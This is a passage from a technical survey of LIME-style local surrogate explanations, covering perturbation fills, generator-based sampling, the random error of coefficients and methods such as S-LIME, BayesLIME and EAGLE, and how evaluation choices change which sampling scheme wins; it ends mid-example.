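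For images, the analyst has to choose what replaces a missing patch, and the fill can itself carry information. *POMELO* (Ademi, Noppel and Wressnegger, 2026) explains a network that classifies the hair colour of celebrities. Filling the missing patches with black shifted the network's predictions strongly towards black hair.

By default, LIME fills each image patch with its own average colour. This fails if the patch was nearly uniform, because the filled version looks the same as the original. The outline of a patch can also reveal what was in it. In *Inpainting Insights*, Lindl, Chaves and Garreau (2026) tried eight simple fills, including black and several kinds of average colour, on a photograph of a sticking plaster. None of the eight explanations ranked the plaster as the most important part of the image.

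Ademi and colleagues measured how unusual the altered images are to a network trained on the same faces, using the distance between the images' internal features and those of the training data:

| Images | Distance score |
|---|---|
| Unaltered faces | 413 |
| Patches in their average colour | 423 |
| Blurred patches | 496 |
| Grey patches | 611 |
| Photographs of other subjects | 640 |
| Black patches | 717 |
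| Random noise | 1,388 |

Faces with black patches are further from the training data than photographs that do not show faces. Faces with patches filled with an average colour, which is LIME's default, are almost as close to the training data as unaltered faces. The images were only 64 pixels wide and the patches were small, so this fill probably looked like mild pixelation. Larger patches in sharper photographs would stand out more.

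### Early attempts at realistic points

Kleinlein, Hepburn and colleagues (2022), in *Sampling Based On Natural Image Statistics Improves Local Surrogate Explainers*, tested whether more realistic points lead to better surrogates. They began with a random forest trained on half-moons data. Around each of 50 instances, they drew points uniformly within 0.2 of the instance in each feature, then transformed them in stages to resemble the real data more closely. As the points became more realistic, the surrogate's coefficients approached those of a surrogate fitted to the true distribution.

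The population formula predicts this, since similar effective distributions give similar coefficients. Kleinlein and colleagues concede that the result may seem trivial. The result also assumes that the surrogate fitted to the true distribution is better, which is the point in dispute.

Their second experiment compared explanations of 25 clear images with explanations of their distorted copies. To produce the explanations, they blurred patches, added noise to them or changed their contrast instead of covering them. With LIME's usual cosine distance, matching the alteration to the distortion (blurring patches to explain a blurred image, for example) made the explanations at least as similar as the default fill did. With a distance based on human perception, the explanations were more similar overall, but matching no longer helped consistently.

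Explanations can be similar without being good. A slight blur removes little from a patch, so the model's output barely changes and all the coefficients are small. Two sets of small coefficients are close together even if the largest ones fall on different patches, and the measure did not correct for their size. According to *Back to the Baseline* (2025), fills that keep an image realistic also remove less information from it, and generated fills do not resolve this trade-off.

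### Generated images

Inpainting models are networks that fill a gap in a picture with plausible content. Lindl and colleagues added one called LaMa to LIME and named the result LILI. The rest of the procedure stays the same, including the random choice of patches and the linear surrogate.

A good generator can undo the removal that the surrogate is supposed to learn from. In one photograph, the removed region covered three rose hips but left a few of their pixels visible at its edge. The generator LaMa used those pixels to paint the rose hips back in, and the classifier's confidence stayed the same. When Lindl and colleagues widened the region by eight pixels, LaMa painted background instead and the confidence dropped sharply.

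The experiments compared LILI with plain LIME and with LIME-G, an earlier method that uses an older inpainting model. Realism was measured by the Fréchet inception distance, which compares the network features of real and altered images and is better when lower. The quality score is computed by cropping the image to the region that an explanation marks as important. It is lower, and therefore better, when the crop is small and the classifier still recognises it. Agreement measures how similarly ten repeated runs rank the top ten patches, where 1 is perfect.

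| | LIME | LIME-G | LILI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from real images | 30.5 | 56.5 | 6.7 |
| Quality score, best setting | −1.63 | −1.74 | −1.82 |
| Agreement between runs | 0.89 | 0.72 | 0.85 |
| Seconds per explanation | 4.4 | about 9 | about 12 |

The older inpainting model made the images less realistic than plain patches of average colour did, so using a generator does not guarantee realistic images. LILI's images are much more realistic by this measure, but a model that put every object back and perfectly restored the original photographs would also score well, close to zero, even though it would make the explanation useless.

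The gain in quality is modest. The score is a difference of logarithms, so an improvement of 0.19 is equivalent to a crop about 17% smaller that the classifier recognises equally well. This improvement is an average over 100 images, and scores vary by far more than 0.19 from image to image. LILI's explanations are also slightly less repeatable than LIME's. Lindl and colleagues suggest this is because the content painted into one patch depends on which other patches are missing.

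Ademi and colleagues go further and let the generator change the whole image. One of their generators is a normalizing flow, a network that converts an image into a point in a simple bell-shaped distribution and can convert it back exactly. They mix the instance's point with a random one and convert the result into a new face. Because patches are no longer simply on or off, the surrogate's inputs are the amounts by which each patch has changed.

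The altered faces had a distance score of 398, slightly lower than that of unaltered faces. The explanations also overlapped more with the regions people had marked as hair. Each fill scored best on fidelity when the test removed pixels with that same fill, so the fidelity results mostly reflected the test. Generating 1,000 images took about five seconds with the flow and 35 seconds with a diffusion model, compared with two seconds for LIME's usual fills.

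### Generated text

LIME-LLM uses a language model to fill the gaps in a sentence without changing the remaining words. It generates one sentence for each pattern of gaps. It instructs the model to preserve the classifier's label in half of the 20 sentences and to push the text towards a different label in the other half. Mihaila and colleagues contrast this with LLiMe, which paraphrases freely. A paraphrase changes several things at once, so fitting a surrogate cannot show which of them changed the output.

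They explained 150 texts, 50 from each of three collections, for sentiment, hateful language and grammar. The scores below are AUCs for ranking the words that people had marked as important above the other words, so 0.5 is again chance. Unlike the other methods, integrated gradients requires access to the model's internals.

| Method | Sentiment | Hateful language | Grammar |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.51 | 0.34 | 0.26 |
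| SHAP | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.54 |
| LLiMe | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.39 |
| LIME-LLM | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.60 |

LIME-LLM has the highest score in every column, but LIME's scores for hateful language and grammar are oddly low. Mihaila and colleagues attribute the grammar result to broken sentences providing no signal. Without a signal, though, the score should be near 0.5. LIME's score of 0.26 means that it ranked the marked words below the others about three times out of four. Reversing its ranking would give 0.74, well above LIME-LLM's 0.60, and would also give the highest score for hateful language. LIME's coefficients therefore contained information, and the way the comparison handled their signs may account for much of the gap.

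The scores also measure agreement with people, not with the classifier. If a classifier relied on punctuation, a faithful explanation would highlight punctuation and score badly. LIME-LLM has an advantage because a language model can already identify which words people find important. LIME-LLM's method of choosing gaps favours words with strong sentiment, and Mihaila and colleagues tuned its instructions partly on explanations that a language model had written. Some of the agreement may therefore come from the generator instead of the classifier. Twenty sentences are also too few to determine a separate coefficient for each word in a text of 20 words or more, so the penalty in the fit determines the rest.

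### What the generator adds

A generator can improve the query points, but the explanation then also depends on the generator. With the same classifier and texts, LIME-LLM's score fell from 0.68 to 0.58 for sentiment and from 0.63 to 0.55 for hateful language when Mihaila and colleagues replaced Claude Sonnet 4.5 with GPT-4.1. Both lower scores were below those of integrated gradients. Language models also tend to replace "terrible" with "poor" when instructed to use a word with the opposite meaning, much as LaMa painted the rose hips back in. LIME-LLM's instructions forbid such synonyms. LLiMe produced no valid explanation for 86% of the hateful texts, probably because the language model refused to paraphrase them.

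Realistic generation also brings back the correlations that Janzing and colleagues want to break. Ademi and colleagues acknowledge that their method explains the model and the data distribution together. If every blond person in the training photographs had blue eyes, the generator would change hair and eye color together, and the explanation would highlight both even if the classifier used only hair color. They see this as a useful way to discover such links in the data, but it would mislead someone who wants to know what the classifier itself uses.

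The same applies to tables. With a flow trained on the patients' records in the earlier temperature example, the nurse's unused rating would get credit again. Good generators are also hard to build for tables. According to the slides from Interpretable Machine Learning, a sampler that respects the features' joint distribution is particularly difficult to derive when there are many features or a mixture of numbers and categories. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* supports keeping perturbations close to the data, but adds that the analyst must then verify the generator as well. Unrealistic patients are easy to spot in a list of query points, but it is much harder to notice that a generator leaves out a rare but real kind of patient, because every point it produces looks plausible.

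*Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration* (2025) presents ReCalX, which recalibrates the model's outputs for perturbed inputs so that the probabilities are more reliable when parts of the input are missing. It leaves the perturbed inputs unchanged, so it needs no generator. The surrogate is then fitted to the recalibrated probabilities, which may differ from those the deployed model would return for the same inputs.

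## How much of an explanation is chance, and how can fewer queries do the work?

When an analyst runs LIME twice on the same applicant and gets different income coefficients, the difference is random error. More queries reduce this error, but not the systematic difference between sampling schemes.

The cubic model used earlier, f = x₁ + (x₁ − x₂)³, shows both. The table gives the coefficient of x₁, estimated without a kernel, and its standard error, the typical distance between one run's result and the large-sample value.

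| Queries | Independent normal draws | Uniform draws on [−3, 3] |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 7 ± 0.62 | 15.4 ± 0.68 |
| 5,000 | 7 ± 0.20 | 15.4 ± 0.22 |
| 500,000 | 7 ± 0.02 | 15.4 ± 0.02 |

The standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of queries, so going from 5,000 to 500,000 cuts it to a tenth. The gap of 8.4 between the columns stays the same. An analyst who reran only one scheme would get coefficients that agree to within a few per cent, with no sign that the other scheme gives a very different answer.

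A coefficient can be the same on every run and still be wrong. The 7-by-7 grid returns 20 every time, although the model's slope at the instance is 1. Using fixed training rows, as DLIME does, also gives exactly repeatable results. Amoukou and Brunel found that LIME assigns importance to locally irrelevant features. This error is also systematic, since it remains even with exact computation.

### What the random error depends on

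*What does LIME really see in images?* (2021) proves that LIME's coefficients converge to fixed limits as the number of queries grows, and that a number of queries proportional to 1/ε² is enough to come within ε of those limits. This bound is too loose for planning. With 20 image patches, a kernel width of 1 and a target error of 0.1, it comes to tens of trillions of queries, before multiplying by a constant factor. Tan and colleagues prove a similar bound, which grows exponentially with the number of patches.

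A rough formula is more useful. If the features are independent, the standard error of a coefficient is about

s / (σ √(nφ))

Here s is the typical size of the surrogate's error, σ is the feature's standard deviation under the effective distribution, n is the number of queries, and φ is the effective sample fraction, so nφ is the equivalent number of equally weighted points. The formula treats the surrogate's errors as unrelated to the features. In the cubic example, the errors are largest far from the centre, where points also influence the slope most, so the formula gives 0.10 for 5,000 normal draws instead of the correct 0.20.

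For an exactly linear model s is zero, and for a curved one the part that the surrogate cannot fit acts like noise.

The formula also shows why narrow kernels are so costly. For a smooth model and a small kernel width h, the surrogate's error s shrinks like h² and σ shrinks like h. With wide sampling and d features, φ shrinks like h^d. The standard error is then proportional to

h^(1 − d/2) / √n

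With ten features, halving the kernel width multiplies the standard error by 16, and offsetting that takes 256 times as many queries. GLIME samples directly from the narrow neighbourhood, which keeps φ at 1, and the standard error then falls as the neighbourhood shrinks. Near a jump in the model's output, however, s does not shrink with h, so the coefficients get noisier as h decreases, even with local sampling.

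### Gruber's experiments

In a student seminar project, Gruber measured how much LIME's coefficients varied across repeated runs, using the R package and two small datasets. The Boston housing data had 12 numerical features, and Gruber sorted all the numerical features in the bike rental data into categories. In some trials, Gruber explained a single prediction 100 times and recorded the range containing the middle 95% of each coefficient's values. In the larger experiments, Gruber explained ten randomly chosen instances ten times each and averaged the standard deviations of the coefficients.

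More query points made the coefficients steadily more stable on both datasets. On the housing data, the coefficients were consistently less stable with the default bins than with draws from a normal distribution or a density estimate, which gave similar results.

The spread of the coefficients also depended heavily on the black-box model. Coefficients varied widely for a decision tree but hardly at all for a linear regression. Gruber then made a random forest smoother in steps, from a single tree with leaves of at least one row to 91 trees with leaves of at least ten, and the spread fell. In the opposite test, Gruber repeatedly doubled the number of trees in a boosted model, and the coefficients became less stable as long as the extra trees kept reducing the training error. Both results fit the formula, because a rougher model leaves the surrogate with larger errors.

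Unusual instances had less effect on the bike data than on the housing data. Gruber compared an instance that had the most common category of every feature to one that had the rarest, and the difference was barely visible.

Gruber compared standard deviations directly, so some of the gap between bins and the other methods may come from the different scales of their coefficients. But bins also add noise, because the surrogate cannot represent changes in the model's output within a bin. For example, a linear model might rise by 1 for each standard deviation of ten independent normal features, with the instance in the top quarter of each. With 5,000 draws and no kernel, each binned coefficient is 1.69 with a standard error of 0.07. Without bins, the coefficients would not vary.

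Adding features one at a time showed no clear trend, and Gruber concluded that users need not worry about a large number of features. That conclusion probably depends on the default kernel, which widens as features are added, so most query points still influence the explanation. It does not apply to a narrow kernel of fixed width. Gruber also trained a new forest for each added feature, so the model changed along with the number of features.

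Gruber recommends rerunning an explanation a few times and averaging the results. Averaging has much the same effect as using a larger sample, and the separate runs also show how much the coefficients vary. If the kernel gives the points little weight, pooling the points from all the runs into one fit is better, because the ridge penalty shrinks the coefficients in every small run and averaging does not undo this.

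### S-LIME: when to stop sampling

Rerunning an explanation shows how noisy it is, but not how many queries would be enough. Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021) proposed a test for determining that number in *S-LIME*, a different method from the one of the same name by Gaudel and colleagues. They first trained a random forest of 500 trees on breast cancer data with 30 features, then ran LIME 100 times on one patient, using 1,000 query points each time. Only three features were among the top five in every run.

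S-LIME concentrates on the step that selects features. The lasso adds features one by one, each time choosing the one most strongly correlated with what the surrogate has not yet explained. Write c₁ and c₂ for these correlations for the two leading candidates, and v for the variance across query points of the quantity whose average is c₁ − c₂. S-LIME accepts the leader if

c₁ − c₂ > z √(2v/n)

where z is 1.645 for a 5% error rate. The 2 is there because the comparison is with a second, equally noisy run. Suppose that 1,000 points give a gap of 0.02 and that v is 0.25. The threshold is 0.037, so the order of the two features is still uncertain. The gap is 0.89 standard errors, and the method estimates that it needs 1,000 × (1.645/0.89)², or about 3,400 points. It draws a new sample of that size and starts again, up to a limit that the user sets.

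Zhou and colleagues tested S-LIME on 50 patients from each of two datasets, with 20 runs per patient. They measured agreement between runs with the Jaccard index, which is 1 when two runs select the same features. For the top five features in the breast cancer data, agreement rose from 0.80 with LIME to 0.84 with S-LIME. For a neural network that predicts sepsis from 600 features (25 measurements over 24 hours), agreement rose from 0.34 to 0.99.

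S-LIME saves no queries in these tests. LIME used 1,000 points, while S-LIME could use up to 10,000 for the breast cancer data and 100,000 for sepsis, so much of the improvement comes from more points. Users do benefit from not having to guess the number in advance. If two features matter equally, no number of points will separate them, and S-LIME runs until it reaches its limit.

S-LIME draws all its points from LIME's usual sampling distribution, so the effective distribution stays the same. It therefore makes LIME's usual answer more repeatable, whether or not that answer suits the user. Agreement between runs does not show that a ranking is correct. In one test, Zhou and colleagues used a known formula of five features and stated that x₁ should come before x₂. But the formula's slopes at their test point are 10.9 for x₁ and 11.3 for x₂, which is the reverse order. S-LIME's perfect agreement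 over 20 runs could not reveal this error.

### BayesLIME: an interval for each coefficient

Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Post hoc Explanations*, estimated the uncertainty in each coefficient. Their method, BayesLIME, treats the model's outputs as a linear formula plus random error, with more error allowed at points far from the instance. It returns the same coefficients as LIME with a ridge penalty of 1, along with a range for each. In one example, the ranges from 100 query points overlapped too much to show which feature was most important, but 2,000 points were enough to identify it.

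The method also estimates how many more queries the user needs. After S initial queries, the number still to go is

G = 4s² / (π̄ (W/1.96)²) − S

Here s² is the average squared error of the surrogate, weighted by the kernel, π̄ is the average kernel weight, and W is the margin the user will accept on either side of a coefficient at 95% confidence. With 200 initial queries, s² = 0.01, π̄ = 0.5 and a margin of 0.02, the formula gives about 570 more queries. For images of handwritten fours, the estimates ranged from 200 to 5,000 at the loosest margin that Slack and colleagues tried, so a single default number of queries would suit few of the images.

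Slack and colleagues checked the ranges by computing them from 100 queries and counting how often they contained the coefficient from 10,000 queries. Over two tabular datasets and several classes of images, this happened between 91% and 97% of the time, close to the intended 95%. The reference coefficients came from the same sampling scheme, so the ranges cover only random error. Slack and colleagues also prove that with unlimited queries, the uncertainty about the coefficients disappears but the surrogate's misfit remains. In the cubic example, normal and uniform draws would give two narrow ranges that are far apart, each correct for its own sampling scheme.

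The ranges can also be too narrow even if they are meant to cover only random error. Because s² already includes the kernel weights, dividing it by π̄ cancels them, and the formula counts every query in full, however small its weight. With ten normally distributed features and a kernel width of 0.5, 5,000 queries give about as much information as 30 equally weighted ones, so the range would be roughly 13 times too narrow, ignoring the penalty. The tests used LIME's default settings, under which the weights usually vary much less.

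BayesLIME can also choose its own query points, which Slack and colleagues call focused sampling. In each round it draws a pool of candidates and calculates how uncertain the surrogate's prediction is for each:

s² (1 + zᵀVz)

Here z is the candidate and V is a matrix that describes how uncertain the coefficients still are in each direction. The method then picks a batch of candidates at random, with higher probability for more uncertain ones, queries the model at those points and refits the surrogate. On 100 photographs of French bulldogs, focused sampling came within a distance of 0.1 of the reference coefficients after 300 queries, while random sampling needed more than 450.

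### Green LIME: placing points by design

Statisticians have long planned experiments so that a few measurements give the most precise estimates. In *Green LIME* (2025), Stadler, Müller and Harman apply this idea to LIME, partly to save energy. They choose the points that minimise the determinant of the coefficients' covariance matrix, a single number that measures their joint uncertainty.

With one feature, the search begins with equal weight on 201 evenly spaced positions and shifts weight between them until further shifts barely help. It ends with weight on about two positions, one on each side of the instance. Repeating a query to a deterministic model gives no new information, so the method scatters the remaining queries closely around these positions and adds the instance itself.

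The test used a polynomial with one feature, 11 instances and ten query points per explanation, repeated 100 times. The weighted squared error was lower than LIME's at ten of the 11 instances, by between almost nothing and 21%. At the other instance, on the edge of the range, it was 35% higher. Stadler and colleagues do not report how many queries were saved. They also chose the kernel widths with a method that runs LIME many times, and they acknowledge that this would be unsuitable if queries were expensive.

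The theory behind the design assumes that measurements are noisy and that the surrogate's systematic error is negligible. Stadler and colleagues point out that the opposite is true for a deterministic black-box model, where the only error comes from the surrogate's misfit. But they argue that complex models have ragged surfaces, whose small jumps behave like noise.

The criterion also does little to keep the sampled points close to the instance. For two points at distance u on either side of the instance, the kernel weights are equal and cancel, which leaves a determinant of 1/u², so points further out always score better. In the paper's illustration, the points end up about two kernel widths from the instance, but this may be due more to the spacing of the search grid than to the criterion.

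### EAGLE: choosing the most informative points

Chugh, Prasad and Shah (2026) put the kernel back into the choice. Their method, EAGLE, which they present in *Informative Perturbation Selection for Uncertainty-Aware Post-hoc Explanations*, uses the same statistical model as BayesLIME but scores each candidate by

π(z) zᵀVz

The best candidate is the one that is expected to reduce the uncertainty about the coefficients most, counting its kernel weight. Suppose that V is 0.10 for the first feature and 0.02 for the second, with no link between them:

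| Candidate | Kernel weight | zᵀVz | EAGLE's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.080 |
| (3, 0) | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.045 |
| (0, 1) | 0.80 | 0.02 | 0.016 |

Focused sampling would favour (3, 0), which has almost no weight in the fit. EAGLE picks (1, 0), and the uncertainty for the first feature falls from 0.10 to 0.10/1.08 = 0.093. In the experiments, EAGLE started with ten random queries, then repeatedly took the ten best of 1,000 candidates. It scores all the candidates in a round before querying any, so one batch can contain ten near-copies of the same point.

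Chugh and colleagues tested EAGLE on four tabular and two image datasets, with 50 instances from each, and counted how many queries it needed to match BayesLIME's focused sampling at 500. EAGLE needed 310 to 390 queries (22% to 38% fewer) to match it on D-efficiency, which measures how much the queries reduce the coefficients' joint uncertainty. It needed 60 to 240 (52% to 88% fewer) to match it on a measure of how consistently repeated runs rank the features and give them the same signs.

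D-efficiency is nearly the quantity that EAGLE is built to maximise. It depends only on the positions and weights of the points, not on the black-box model, so it cannot show whether the coefficients are right. The consistency result is stronger evidence, though it too measures only random error. A third comparison, of the top five features across runs, is harder to interpret. DLIME has no random steps and should score 1, but it scored between 0.12 and 0.41, so something other than the query points must have varied between the runs.

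A method that uses fewer queries can still take longer. On the COMPAS data about criminal defendants, EAGLE took 0.65 seconds with 50 queries, while plain LIME took 0.11 seconds with 500. Choosing queries carefully is worthwhile only if each query is slow or costs money.

### When the chosen points change the answer

Selecting which points to query changes the effective distribution unless the fit corrects for the selection. One example is the function f(x) = x + x³, explained at x = 0 with a kernel width of 0.5. Fitting a line to uniform draws from −3 to 3, weighted by the kernel, gives a slope of 1.75, with a standard error of about 0.03 for 500 queries.

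With a single feature and no intercept, EAGLE's score is highest √2 kernel widths on either side of the instance, whatever the model has returned so far. After the initial queries, nearly all the points fall near −0.71 and 0.71, and the slope settles near 1.5. The shift of 0.25 is about eight times the random error that careful selection was supposed to reduce, and more queries would not remove it. Placing points two kernel widths out, as in Green LIME's illustration, gives a slope of about 2.

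The standard correction divides each point's weight by how much the selection raised its chance of being queried. None of the three methods does this, although focused sampling could, because every candidate has some chance of selection. But the corrected weights would be less equal, which would offset part of the reduction in queries. EAGLE always takes the top candidates and Green LIME queries only around a few positions, so neither has points elsewhere whose weights could be increased.

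Slack and colleagues tested whether focused sampling changes the explanation. After about 1,000 queries, its coefficients were within 0.06 of those from 10,000 random queries, so the researchers concluded that the bias is minimal in practice. Their features were image patches that are either present or absent, which leaves little room for extreme points. Incomes and debts can have much more extreme values, so the result may not hold for tabular data that hasn't been binned.

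Neither focused sampling nor EAGLE targets regions where the model is nonlinear. EAGLE's score does not use the model's outputs, and in focused sampling the outputs only change a factor that all candidates share. EAGLE's guarantees assume that the model is linear apart from random noise, in which case the choice of points would not shift the coefficients. But if a deterministic model were linear near the instance, one more query than there are features would determine every coefficient exactly, leaving no random error for better sampling to reduce.

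## How can one judge and choose a sampling scheme?

A repeatable explanation can still describe the wrong region, so papers usually compare sampling schemes by fidelity, which is how closely the surrogate's outputs match the model's. Fidelity is measured on test points, and the ranking of the schemes depends largely on where those points lie. A least-squares surrogate has the smallest average squared error of all linear formulas on its own effective distribution, so if the test points also come from that distribution, no other scheme can produce a linear surrogate with lower error.

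The table shows this for the cubic model used earlier, f = x₁ + (x₁ − x₂)³, with no kernel and unlimited query points. The scores are R², which is 1 for a perfect surrogate, 0 for one that always predicts the average output, and negative for one that does worse than that.

| Surrogate fitted on | Coefficients | Scored on training data | Scored on independent normal draws | Scored on uniform draws |
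|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | (1.6, −0.6) | 0.96 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Independent normal draws | (7, −6) | −3.7 | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| Uniform draws on [−3, 3] | (15.4, −14.4) | −29.8 | −0.42 | 0.76 |

In every column, the best score belongs to the surrogate fitted on that column's distribution. The reason is that the errors of a least-squares surrogate g_q are uncorrelated, under its own distribution q, with every linear function of the features. For any other linear surrogate g,

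E_q[(f − g)²] = E_q[(f − g_q)²] + E_q[(g_q − g)²]

The last term is the average squared gap between the two surrogates' predictions, so it can't be negative. On the training data, for example, the surrogate from independent draws has an average squared error of 5.88, of which 0.05 is error that no linear formula can avoid and 5.83 is the gap between the two surrogates. A penalty, bins or a small sample can make the result less exact without removing the advantage.

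Fresh test points from the same distribution as the fitted points, like the 50,000 that Shrestha and colleagues drew with LEMON's own sampling method, only guard against overfitting. Overfitting can be a minor problem. In *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (2026), errors on new points differed from those on the fitted points by at most 0.005 across 48 comparisons.

Scoring each surrogate on its own distribution isn't fair either. On the diagonal of the table, training data would come first (0.96), uniform draws second (0.76) and independent normal draws last (0.64), but this order mostly reflects how close to linear the model is in each region. The order also depends on the measure. The typical errors, listed in the same order, are 0.22, 20.5 and 6.9, which would put uniform draws last.

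Laugel and colleagues avoided part of the problem by testing in a ball that does not depend on the sampler, but the choice of ball still needs to be justified.

### Explanation as function approximation

Han and colleagues describe local explanations in a way that makes this dependence explicit. For an instance x₀, an explanation is the surrogate

g* = argmin over g in G of E[ ℓ(f, g, x₀, ξ) ]

Here ξ is a random change to the instance, drawn from a neighbourhood distribution Z, and ℓ is a loss that is zero only if f and g agree throughout the neighbourhood. Eight well-known methods fit this description, with different neighbourhoods and losses. They include LIME, Kernel SHAP, which also fits a weighted linear surrogate, and SmoothGrad, which averages the model's gradient over noisy copies of the instance. The description also requires f and g to take the same inputs, so LIME with binned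 features fits it only loosely.

By the no free lunch theorem described earlier, every surrogate has some neighbourhood where its largest loss is at least

d(f, G) = min over g of max over x of ℓ

For the cubic model on the square from −3 to 3, with absolute error as the loss, d(f, G) is 54. The surrogate fitted to the training data has a typical error of 0.22 on real rows but is off by 212 at the corner (3, −3). The linear surrogate with coefficients (28, −27) limits the worst error to 54, but few users would accept its typical error of 11.8 on real rows in exchange.

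The theorem makes no assumptions about the data or the type of model, but it concerns only the largest loss, not the average. If the model belongs to G, d(f, G) is zero and the theorem rules nothing out. Han and colleagues conclude that looking for the best explanation is futile until one has specified the neighbourhood.

### The test can pick the winner

Many evaluations change the features that an explanation ranks highest or lowest and record how much the model's output moves. Han and colleagues tried two versions of this test on a neural network that predicts life expectancy, using 100 test cases. LIME, Kernel SHAP and three related methods performed best when the researchers set the lowest-ranked features to zero, but SmoothGrad and the plain gradient performed best when they added normally distributed noise to those features.

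Even a linear model can produce this reversal. Suppose a bank's model were exactly the surrogate from the first loan example, with a slope of 0.129 per 10,000 of income and −0.140 per 10,000 of debt. The applicant earns 50,000 and owes 20,000. Setting income to zero moves the output by 0.65 and setting debt to zero moves it by 0.28, so an explanation that ranks income higher scores better on the first test. Noise with a standard deviation of 10,000 in each feature typically moves the output by 0.13 through income and 0.14 through debt, so the opposite ranking scores better on the second test, even though both rankings describe the model correctly.

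*Back to the Baseline* proves the general version for linear models. If the test replaces features with zero, methods that multiply slopes by feature values, or do something equivalent, score best. If the test adds uniform noise, the plain gradient and SmoothGrad score best. The ranking of more than 15 methods on a large image classifier also changed with the replacement used. Rankings were more stable when the test started from a blank image and added the important pixels back. But most of that test's score came from images far from the network's training data, so a stable ranking doesn't prove that a test is good.

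### What recent evaluations varied

Recent benchmarks mostly hold the sampling scheme fixed. Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data*, compared LIME, Kernel SHAP and feature ablation on 32 datasets. Feature ablation replaces one feature at a time with its mean and records the change in output. One measure of faithfulness, which runs from −1 to 1, compares each feature's score with the change in output from perturbing that feature. For cases that all the models classified correctly, feature ablation averaged between 0.81 and 0.94 across groups of models, and LIME between −0.08 and 0.28.

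According to the benchmark paper, feature ablation and the measure rely on similar perturbations. On selectivity, which removes features in order of importance, the three methods' averages differed by at most 0.05 in each group.

LIME also always used the same setting, with 200 normally distributed query points and a kernel width of 0.1. If the noise had a standard deviation of 1, those 200 points would be worth less than one equally weighted point even with four features, the fewest in any of the datasets. Pereira and colleagues also suspect that the kernel width contributed to LIME's low scores, but they didn't vary it. The scores are evidence about this configuration of LIME, but provide little evidence about LIME with other samplers.

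Bouyahia and Kalogeratos (2026), in *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees*, kept the sampling fixed and replaced the linear surrogate with a decision tree that has smooth splits. On perturbed points for California house prices, R² rose from 0.30 to 0.96. The linear surrogate's explanations were almost perfectly repeatable on the same data, with a stability score of 0.999, but they missed most of what the model did. On another housing dataset, the linear surrogate had the higher R², 0.87 against 0.71. Comparing surrogates on the same sampling scheme can separate the error due to the surrogate's form from the error due to the sampled points, which comparing whole methods can't do.

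*Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) is an exception because it varied the neighbourhood. It compared standard LIME with a protocol-aware version, which draws its query points differently and then repairs them, across 12 combinations of model and dataset. In five of the 12, switching versions changed the sign of the correlation between the explanation's scores and the effect of replacing features with their means. Averaged over four datasets, LIME's correlation for deep neural networks fell from 0.28 to −0.07, and two other methods swapped places in the ranking when they were also made protocol-aware.

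This is good evidence that the neighbourhood can reverse a conclusion. It is weaker evidence about which neighbourhood is better, because the sampling and the repair changed together, and because the test replaced single features with their means, which ignores relationships between features much as a standard sampler does.

An explanation can also change with little change in its fidelity. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) explained predictions for 120 people in the Adult census data while changing how numerical features were binned. LIME's coefficients changed, but its R² hardly did. The study compared the changes with the differences between random seeds, which is also the right baseline for comparing samplers.

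An average can hide errors where they matter most to the reader. If an explanation names only income and debt, a reader will expect similar results for inputs with the same income and debt, whatever their other features. *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* measures how well this expectation holds, separately from fidelity, and calls it relevance. LIME did better on fidelity but worse on relevance.

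### Start from the question

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, argue that such conflicts are more than measurement errors, because "faithful" leaves open which inputs to compare, what counts as a good response from the model, and how to combine the results. For example, the earlier model approves anyone with a steady job or a co-signer. If an applicant has both, an explanation that names only the job gets a perfect score on sufficiency, because the job alone keeps the approval. The same explanation gets the worst possible score on comprehensiveness, because removing the job doesn't change the model's output.

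Their case study concerns the notice that US lenders must send when they refuse credit, which must list the principal reasons. The study reconstructs the test implied by one bank's procedure for choosing those reasons. The notice's rules and purpose support some of the procedure's choices but leave others open, and mathematical convenience alone does not justify those.

For a local surrogate, the choice of comparisons is the choice of effective distribution. Three common questions lead to different ones:

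| Question | Query points | Centre | Width | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How does the output vary among people like this one? | Observed rows, or rows with small correlated noise | The instance | Wide enough to hold many more rows than features | Credit for unused features that are correlated with used ones |
| What does the function do when one input alone changes? | Independent changes to each feature | The instance | The size of change the reader has in mind | Off-data points |
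| Where does the decision flip? | Points on both sides of the boundary | The nearest boundary point | Narrow enough for the boundary to be almost straight | An answer that depends on how the features are scaled |

The first question suits a bank that wants to know how scores differ among its customers. The second suits an auditor checking what the program does with a particular input, and it also helps to plot the output against that one feature. The third suits an applicant who wants to know what would overturn the decision.

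The weighted sample is worth checking, because the settings alone don't show whether the points match the intended distribution. For every feature, the weighted average should be close to the intended centre and the weighted standard deviation should match the intended width. The effective number of points should be many times the number of features. LIME's defaults for tabular data usually fail the check on averages when the applicant is unusual.

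### Refit under a second scheme

The next step is to fit the surrogate again under another reasonable scheme and compare the signs and order of the coefficients. The second scheme should differ in whatever is most in doubt, such as the width or the correlations between features.

A difference between two schemes' coefficients matters only if it is larger than chance would produce. If the coefficients have standard errors s₁ and s₂ across repeated runs, a gap of more than about 2√(s₁² + s₂²) is unlikely to be due to chance. In the cubic example with 5,000 queries, the coefficients from normal and uniform draws differ by 8.4, well above the threshold of 0.6.

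Scoring each surrogate on the other scheme's points produces a small version of the table at the start of this section. This scoring needs no extra queries because the model's outputs at both sets of points are already available.

Agreement between sampling schemes supports only the results they share. In the cubic example, all three schemes give x₁ a positive coefficient and x₂ a negative one of slightly smaller magnitude. But the coefficient of x₁ varies almost tenfold across the schemes, and x₂ has no influence at the instance. The shared signs describe the model over the wide regions that the schemes cover, so a reader can't use them to infer the effect of a small change at the instance.

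Disagreement is often more informative. Suppose

f = x₁²x₂/2 − x₁/2

where both features are standard normal with a correlation of 0.8, and the applicant is one standard deviation above average in each. With normal query points and no kernel, each coefficient is the average of the model's slope over the sampling distribution. The slope for x₁ is x₁x₂ − 1/2 and the slope for x₂ is x₁²/2, which gives:

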